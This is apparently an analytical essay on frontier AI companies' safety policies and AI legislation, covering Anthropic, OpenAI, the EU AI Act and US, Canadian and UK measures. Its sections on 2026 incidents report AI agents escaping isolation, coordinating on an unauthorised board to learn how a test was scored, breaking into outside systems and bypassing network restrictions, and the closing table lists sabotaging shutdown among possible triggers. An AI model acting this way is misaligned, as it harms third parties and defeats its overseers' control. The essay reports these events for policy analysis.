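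Anthropic's March revision did address the higher levels. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and spelled out another for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. But the matching safeguards remained what Anthropic later called "largely undefined". It is unclear whether the 2023 promise covered those safeguards, because one passage commits the company to define "ASL-4" and another commits it only to define the tests for that level.

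Anthropic revised its policy again on 14 May 2025, narrowing what ASL-3 security had to protect against in the same month that it put that security into effect. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a public model's restrictions, and that a few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may be right, but the change also meant that Anthropic no longer had to delay a model whose weights it couldn't protect from such an employee, as the earlier text might have required.

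The parts of the policy that Anthropic had completed in advance held up better. It built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons because ASL-3 required them, and it activated the safeguards even though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. In 2023 it had predicted that ASL-3 would become a "difficult, binding" constraint within a year or two, and this happened after about twenty months. These commitments may have held because they were already specified, but cost may explain the difference equally well. Anthropic says it could meet ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost and doubts that it could do the same for the higher levels.

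### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped governments.

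Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it matches their standard.

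If Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such models and only one rival is careful, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and not every rival is careful. The same is true if it can't tell what the second rival is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some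 of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a statement in a RAND report that a defence against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The underlying argument is that if one careful company pauses and its competitors don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic took a different view in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it rejected the idea that a model could count as less dangerous because rivals had released dangerous ones, writing that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

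Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people make binding commitments because they expect to be tempted to break them. Rivals were already racing in 2023, and Anthropic wrote the policy with a race to the bottom in mind, so it had less reason to be surprised by competition than by how ambiguous the tests were.

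The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more sympathetic and point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

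According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's safety policy used to start from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. The two approaches give the same result when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't, the default is now to carry on rather than to be cautious.

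Their initial reaction was negative, because a public pledge to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the new openness that came with it. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than keeping a promise the company won't follow. They don't consider keeping the pledge and specifying the exception, for instance by stating how close a rival must be and letting an outsider decide. That would have preserved more of the original promise.

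Anthropic's new transparency measures are mainly a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic must say in each report whether it thinks the risks are justified. If it relies on rivals' behaviour to justify them, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leaders judge that they have removed important information from the public version. Another outsider checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

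### What did OpenAI promise to do at "Critical"?

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

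When OpenAI published this framework, it had specified what a High standard of security might look like but had no Critical standard. The framework's default instruction is nearly the same for all three dangers: "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

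The halt depends on the word "specified", which, read literally, would let OpenAI end it by writing the safeguards down. Other parts of the framework require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but give no measure of what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders, makes that assessment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the group only advises and that the company's leadership decides. According to METR's extracts, the chief executive or a deputy may also accept "any residual risks".

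Outside readers noticed how much the framework left open when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, said it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse, even at the better-developed High level. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz summarized the previous framework's Critical level as the point at which a developer should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier copy or even delete it. The 2025 halt was milder, because OpenAI could resume once it had a standard.

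Another clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, publicly say that it is making the adjustment, conclude that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This clause is narrower than Anthropic's old escape clause, though OpenAI again decides whether the conditions are met.

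Some of the triggers would also come late. One sign that a model has reached Critical for self-improvement is that, for several months in a row, it helps OpenAI produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before this sign appeared. The framework includes an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, but sets no test for one.

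### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI's default applied in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue.

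On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI said in the same announcement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two days later, AFP reported, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. According to OpenAI's launch post, paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, while the most advanced cyber functions stayed limited to a small group of testers.

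| What the 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Mentioned no updated framework in the August warning or the September designation |
| A halt to development at Critical until it had specified safeguards | Paused some work on Astra, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and announced the Critical finding together with the finding that its safeguards were sufficient |
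| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Decided that Astra's safeguards did so |

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were adequate on the same day, so there was no publicly announced period in which the framework clearly required a full halt. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. A stricter reader could argue that the halt should have begun on 7 August, since a model OpenAI couldn't clear should count as Critical. Consistent with the framework's text, OpenAI could reply either that it had not yet made a finding or that it had specified its new controls by listing them that same day.

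It is hard to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient, partly because its framework sets no figure to compare its test results with. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, someone who made ten would get past the refusals at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors that may catch what the model doesn't refuse. In tests of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task, Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none.

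The framework probably influenced what happened. OpenAI had published a definition of Critical, and it applied that label to Astra even though doing so invited scrutiny and meant restricting its new product. If it hadn't taken the definition seriously, it could have kept rating the model High. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. But the company had just suffered an embarrassing security incident and might have done much of this anyway. The framework made OpenAI classify the model and have some safeguards ready, but it did little to determine how good those safeguards had to be or how long the work should take.

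### Pauses that no threshold required

The incident had happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit security flaws. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Astra was not among them. OpenAI said afterwards that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

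OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent.

Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, also paused some of its work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

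OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

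No written trigger clearly required the training pauses. OpenAI's framework ties a halt in development to Critical capability, but the summer pause began as a response to the attack. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework calls for checking the information and reviewing the safeguards, but not for stopping training. The closest trigger is a requirement that models with High cyber capability have safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses them internally on a large scale. Running more than a thousand agents arguably counts as large-scale use, but OpenAI could have complied by shutting down the agents without pausing any training.

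Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, doesn't require a pause after a break-in either. Its two promises to delay depend on how far ahead or how careful Anthropic's rivals are. Six months after dropping its general pledge to pause, the company paused part of its training for a reason that version 3.0 doesn't list.

In August 2026 both companies did more than their published thresholds seem to have required, which counts against the view that companies weaken their promises and then behave as badly as the new text allows. An attack on another company is easier to recognise than a dangerous level of skill in biology. Nobody had to decide whether a score of 48 or 52 percent counted as dangerous, and staff, customers and officials could all see that something had gone wrong.

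But the pauses don't show that written triggers are unnecessary. They came after the agents had escaped, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to stop a model before it does harm. Most lasted weeks, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. Anthropic also has less reason to fear falling behind when a pause is short and a major rival has stopped some of its work too. We don't know what either company would do if safety required a year-long halt while its rivals carried on, which was the case where Anthropic's old pledge mattered most.

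### The Charter clause and the 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made two earlier promises that also left important details for later. In its Charter of April 2018, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and worried that the final stage of developing it could become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

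That example is surprisingly precise for such a sweeping promise, but the Charter doesn't say who estimates the chance or decides whether the rival is safety-conscious, so OpenAI would have to do both. The clause doesn't apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead. If it falls behind, it has a strong incentive to find fault with the rival's values, and it could do so without violating the Charter. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition.

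In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent.

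Even so, nobody could have proved a breach by then, because OpenAI had published neither the total from which to calculate the 20 percent nor a schedule for providing it. If the total was 100 units, the company had to provide 20 by July 2027, and could have provided none in the first year and all of it in the last. If OpenAI later grew to control 1,000 units, the same 20 would be 2 percent of its capacity. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". That might mean a larger amount, since it no longer referred to what OpenAI had secured by 2023, but it also let the company count safety work unrelated to the original problem.

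## What happens when an AI law waits for later rules?

A statute is harder to change than a company's own safety policy, but this is less of an advantage if the statute depends on rules that haven't been written yet. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, left much of its technical content to standards bodies and scheduled its main duties to begin in August 2026. The standards were so late that EU lawmakers postponed the duties.

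Those duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, most of which aren't frontier models. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Among other things, their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

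The Act gives no figure for what counts as "appropriate". Harmonised standards are meant to specify how a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, should test its product and what records it should keep. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, with testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

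Following these standards is voluntary but gives firms a legal advantage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and may then list it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities must presume that a system built to it complies unless they can prove otherwise. Without a listed standard, the duty can still apply, but the firm has to argue from the Act's general wording that its product is accurate enough.

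### Due dates and delivery dates

| Missing part | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards in ten areas | April 2025, then 31 August 2025 | One standard published in October 2026; several others expected by April 2027 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft published on 19 May 2026 |
| National authorities to enforce the Act | 2 August 2025 | Late in some countries |

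The second deadline for the standards was already unrealistic when the Commission adopted it on 23 June 2025, 69 days before it fell due. More than two months earlier, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had told Kroet (2025), a Euronews reporter, that they would probably finish in 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies had by then missed both deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

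Drafting the standards was hard. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, explains that they were the first of their kind, that people from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable. They also couldn't simply copy existing international standards. One covered the management of AI systems, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the Act's.

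In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies could skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. So a company or campaign group that found a fault during the consultation might have to wait for that version to see it corrected.

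The drafters were criticized for being slow, but the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these shortcuts to speed up the work could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records a separate, earlier complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the Commission wasn't making sure the standards bodies worked openly and inclusively.

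The Act allowed, but did not require, the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies missed their deadline. Following those specifications would bring the same presumption. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. Fifteen months later, lawmakers were listing the common specifications among the things that were delayed.

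The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reports that it then missed a second date. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* reports that a senior official said the guidance needed to provide legal certainty and that this took more time. The article cites no outside obstacle as the main cause. The draft came 106 days late. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the EU was by then already moving the deadlines for the duties the draft explained.

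### How lateness became the argument for the Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act and postpone its high-risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She wanted the standards, specifications and guidelines in place before the duties applied.

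Companies made the same argument more bluntly after the guidelines were late. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes a call for policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

There is a reasonable case for this. If the job-software firm had designed its tests in early 2026 from the Act's wording alone, it might have had to redo them when the standard appeared. A large company can afford to do the work twice and hire lawyers to defend its first attempt, but a start-up may not be able to. National authorities might also have interpreted "appropriate" differently, and some countries had no working authority to ask.

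The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the missing rules. Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that the compliance tools were available, or on a final date if it never did. For AI in regulated products, the duties would have begun a year after confirmation, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

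Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), duties for stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and the Commission can't delay it by withholding a decision. But the duties would no longer start sooner if standards were ready early.

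The law postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have started. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the timing as "the very last minute". Until then, a careful company had to prepare for duties that its competitors correctly bet would be postponed.

### What the postponement costs

The standards are optional, so authorities could have enforced the duties without them. They could have let the duties begin and, for the first year, acted only against providers that had made no serious attempt to comply. A firm with no risk assessment at all, for example, would know it had fallen short even without a technical standard. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about the delay and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency.

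Some of the delay's effects will last after it ends. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the job-software firm releases a new product in November 2027, the new timetable lets it keep selling that model for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old timetable, the product would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers' systems have no final deadline.

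This exemption may even discourage improvements. If a significant redesign would trigger all the duties, a provider has a reason to keep an older and perhaps less accurate design.

The postponement also rewarded lateness. Companies that sell high-risk systems gained sixteen months because the drafting committee was slow, and large companies take part in that committee, alongside small firms, researchers and consumer groups. The committee's explanations for the delay are plausible, and no evidence here shows that anyone caused it deliberately. But the next time a standard falls behind, everyone involved will know that the deadline was postponed last time.

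That may happen soon. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, CEN and CENELEC expect to finish several standards only by April 2027, and some governments have called for a freeze on parts of the Act. Finishing in April would leave the Commission about seven months to review the standards before the duties begin in December. The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, so it will have to extend or replace the request if it wants those standards to count as a response to it. It has started writing temporary guidelines in case the standards aren't ready, which is more preparation than it made the first time.

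The Omnibus also leaves more rules for later. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where some of the AI Act's duties can be relaxed because other product laws already give enough protection. It must also publish guidelines on how the Act fits with those laws, and then guidance on monitoring products after sale.

The Omnibus took machines out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's duties won't automatically fill the gap, because lawmakers removed them for machinery. Lawmakers set the 2028 date to avoid this "legal gap", but the technical standards also had a date and weren't ready by it.

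The same law shows that the EU can act quickly when it writes the rule itself. From 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law's adoption, it bans AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems for making child sexual abuse material. A general system is also illegal if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase will cause disputes, but lawmakers didn't delay the ban until a technical standard explained it.

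### Risk tiers that AI companies define for themselves

The AI Act treats frontier models separately, as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act defines this duty much less precisely than the threshold.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. It was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The EU didn't postpone the duties, though it gave the Commission no power to enforce them until August 2026. The delay may have mattered less partly because independent experts wrote the code under the Commission's direction, without needing approval from a committee of national standards bodies.

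OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code, while Meta refused. For each systemic risk, a signatory must normally define its own "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. The signatory must leave a safety margin and explain why it considers the risk below a given tier acceptable. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

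These conditions rule out a tier defined only as "too dangerous", but they leave developers wide discretion over where to set it. Suppose two developers each test biological risk with fifty novices, as the invented developer in the first section did. One sets its top tier at two successful novices and the other at forty. Both tiers are measurable, and neither company's model has reached its tier when the company sets it. If each developer's next model helps twenty novices succeed, only the first company has crossed its limit.

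The second company would have to justify its figure, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge the justification. The office receives the company's framework, can demand more information and can test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk or, in extreme cases, restrict the model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

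But to prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess and reduce the risk as the Act requires, not just that an official would have chosen a stricter tier. The company would reply that it had followed a code the Commission had judged adequate. Without an official figure, the Commission would need strong evidence that a limit of forty successes was indefensible. Frontier developers' own frameworks would probably be part of that evidence, so a loose tier would be easier to defend if most of those frameworks also set loose tiers.

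Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of compliance, so a company that signs the code isn't presumed to comply either. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that, as of October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models. Given how long the high-risk standards have taken, companies will probably go on defining their own tiers for several years. The Commission can also declare the code inadequate and write common rules, but again it has no duty to.

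### What do the American state laws still lack?

US states have passed several laws on frontier developers, and they differ in which part is missing.

| Law | What it provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Thresholds set by the state |
| California SB 813 (2026) | A scheme for organisations that verify AI safety | A duty on developers to use one |
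| California AB 1405 (2026) | A state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | A duty on developers to hire one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | The audits, until 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Duties similar to California's SB 53, from January 2027 | Any further rules from the state |

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that California's two 2026 laws provide for state-approved verifiers but don't require developers to hire them. There is still a sensible reason to set standards for verifiers first. If a state required audits before anyone had defined a competent auditor, each company might pick whichever auditor suited it, as the White House accord permits.

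Illinois did the opposite and set the duty first. Its audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves a year to find people who can carry them out. How strict the audits are will depend on what auditors compare a developer's conduct with. If they compare it with the developer's own framework, the audits will have the same weakness as those under the White House accord.

New York removed an important ban from its AI law before the law took effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's transparency law. The ban was vague because legislators hadn't given a figure for "unreasonable", but it would have let a court rule a release unlawful. The amended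 act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can make further rules.

A finished definition can also leave out events that some people want reported. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters describes the threshold as high, because it covers only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Campaigners want California to lower the threshold so that companies have to report events such as the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

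Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with an executive order telling state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405 and to recommend further laws by 16 November. The recommendations came out two days late. Random Lengths News reports that they would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. No final standards for verifiers or auditors under the two signed laws appear to have come out by late November.

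### Colorado postponed a law that was mostly finished

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. It required the companies that build and use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and spelled out the assessments and notices they had to produce. The attorney general could add rules but didn't have to, and companies could have begun complying without them.

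Governor Jared Polis had doubts about Colorado's AI act when he signed it in May 2024, and he urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before any of the original duties had taken effect, they replaced the act with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027.

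Technology companies had objected to what the act required, and its supporters couldn't keep enough votes for the original version. In Matland's terms this was political implementation, where people know what a policy requires but disagree over whether to have it. Better technical guidance might have won over a few small businesses worried about cost, but it wouldn't have resolved that disagreement.

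The EU and Colorado each allowed about two years before the main duties of their AI laws began, and each postponed those duties shortly before the deadline. The EU attributed its delay to missing standards, which gave its critics a better argument, but Colorado postponed its duties without that problem. So a long gap between passing a law and applying it may itself put the law at risk, because opponents can spend the whole gap asking for changes before the public sees any benefit.

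### Did missing detail sink Canada's AI bill?

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies to identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It defined these as systems that met criteria set in regulations. The government had not yet written those regulations, and expected that writing them would take about two years after the bill passed.

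This made the bill hard to debate. A bank couldn't tell whether the bill would cover its loan software, and a civil liberties group couldn't tell whether it would cover police face recognition. Members of Parliament would in effect have been voting on whether to trust the minister who would write the list. Critics objected to that minister in particular because the department responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have overseen it.

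In autumn 2023 the government proposed amendments that supplied much of what was missing by naming seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts. But the parliamentary committee studying C-27 took the privacy part first and stalled on it in 2024. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended C-27 and every other government bill that hadn't passed.

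A complete definition wouldn't have protected the bill on that day, but it is harder to judge whether one would have got the bill passed earlier. The bill had no list of high-impact systems for about its first sixteen months, and the argument over that gap took up time that a minority government didn't have to spare. But the bill also made little progress in the more than a year it had after the list appeared, when the dispute holding it up was about privacy. The EU's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, included a list of high-risk uses, and the Act still took three years to pass.

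The missing definition probably slowed the bill and lost it supporters, but bundling the AI part with a contested privacy law did more damage, and the change of government ended the bill. Missing detail was no longer the obstacle by then, because the government that took office in 2025 could have brought back the AI part with the seven classes already written. It chose not to, and its AI minister said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

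### A minister's power to rewrite the Online Safety Act

In March 2026, during the House of Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill, the British government proposed an even more open power. It would let the technology secretary use regulations to amend the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful internet content, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets a minister change a statute without a new act of Parliament. The Online Safety Act predates the wide use of AI chatbots, and it was unclear how far it covered them.

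Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told peers the government had deliberately drafted the power broadly. He said the field was moving fast and no "stable technological line" separated one kind of chatbot from another, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. The government would consult, and both Houses would then have to approve any regulations.

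His argument is the usual one for waiting, and it has some force here, because a definition of "chatbot" written in 2023 might have missed the agents of 2026. But uncertainty about where to draw the line is a reason to leave only the definition open, not to let the government choose whether there is a rule at all.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, made that objection, saying that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". She was also unhappy that one person in one department could change what Parliament had spent years debating. Her first complaint is that the minister might do too little and her second is that the minister might do too much, and an open power allows both. A minister could leave it unused, as ministers did with the age checks in the Digital Economy Act, and a later minister could use it to loosen or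 tighten the law in ways that nobody in the 2026 debate had in mind. Parliament's approval is a limited safeguard, because the two Houses can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

Kidron's own amendment instead offered a finished rule. It would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, or one whose supplier hasn't assessed and reduced those risks. She cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan attacks. Lord Hanson replied that her offence would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge, and would apply only to companies based in the UK. The second point is a serious weakness, because most of the best-known chatbots come from American companies.

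Peers backed both amendments, Kidron's by 203 votes to 148 and the government's by 83 to 64. Neither was yet law, because the House of Commons still had to consider them. The government's majority there could remove Kidron's offence and keep the minister's power. The timing and content of any protection would then depend on regulations, which the minister had said would come but which the power didn't require anyone to make.

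## Who could order a dangerous AI system stopped, and on what evidence?

Britain's proposed power over chatbots leaves almost everything to later regulations. American proposals for emergency orders are more specific, but they differ on how much harm justifies an order, whether the harm must already have happened, and whether an official or a judge should decide. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. But the European Commission can already have a general-purpose model taken off the EU market, and the US government has stopped models without a new law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models in June, and access returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

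### What the four American proposals contain

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which became public in October when Politico obtained a copy, would require officials to ask a judge to suspend a model, according to Business Today's summary of Politico's report.

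California's shutdown proposal comes from a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how a shutdown order would work, and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent specialists would test the shutdown procedures. Three members of Congress announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

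| | AI Kill Switch Act | AEGIS draft, as reported | California report, as reported | SAFE AI Act, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing an unintended goal | Foreseeable and imminent danger from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing human control | "Serious and immediate danger" |
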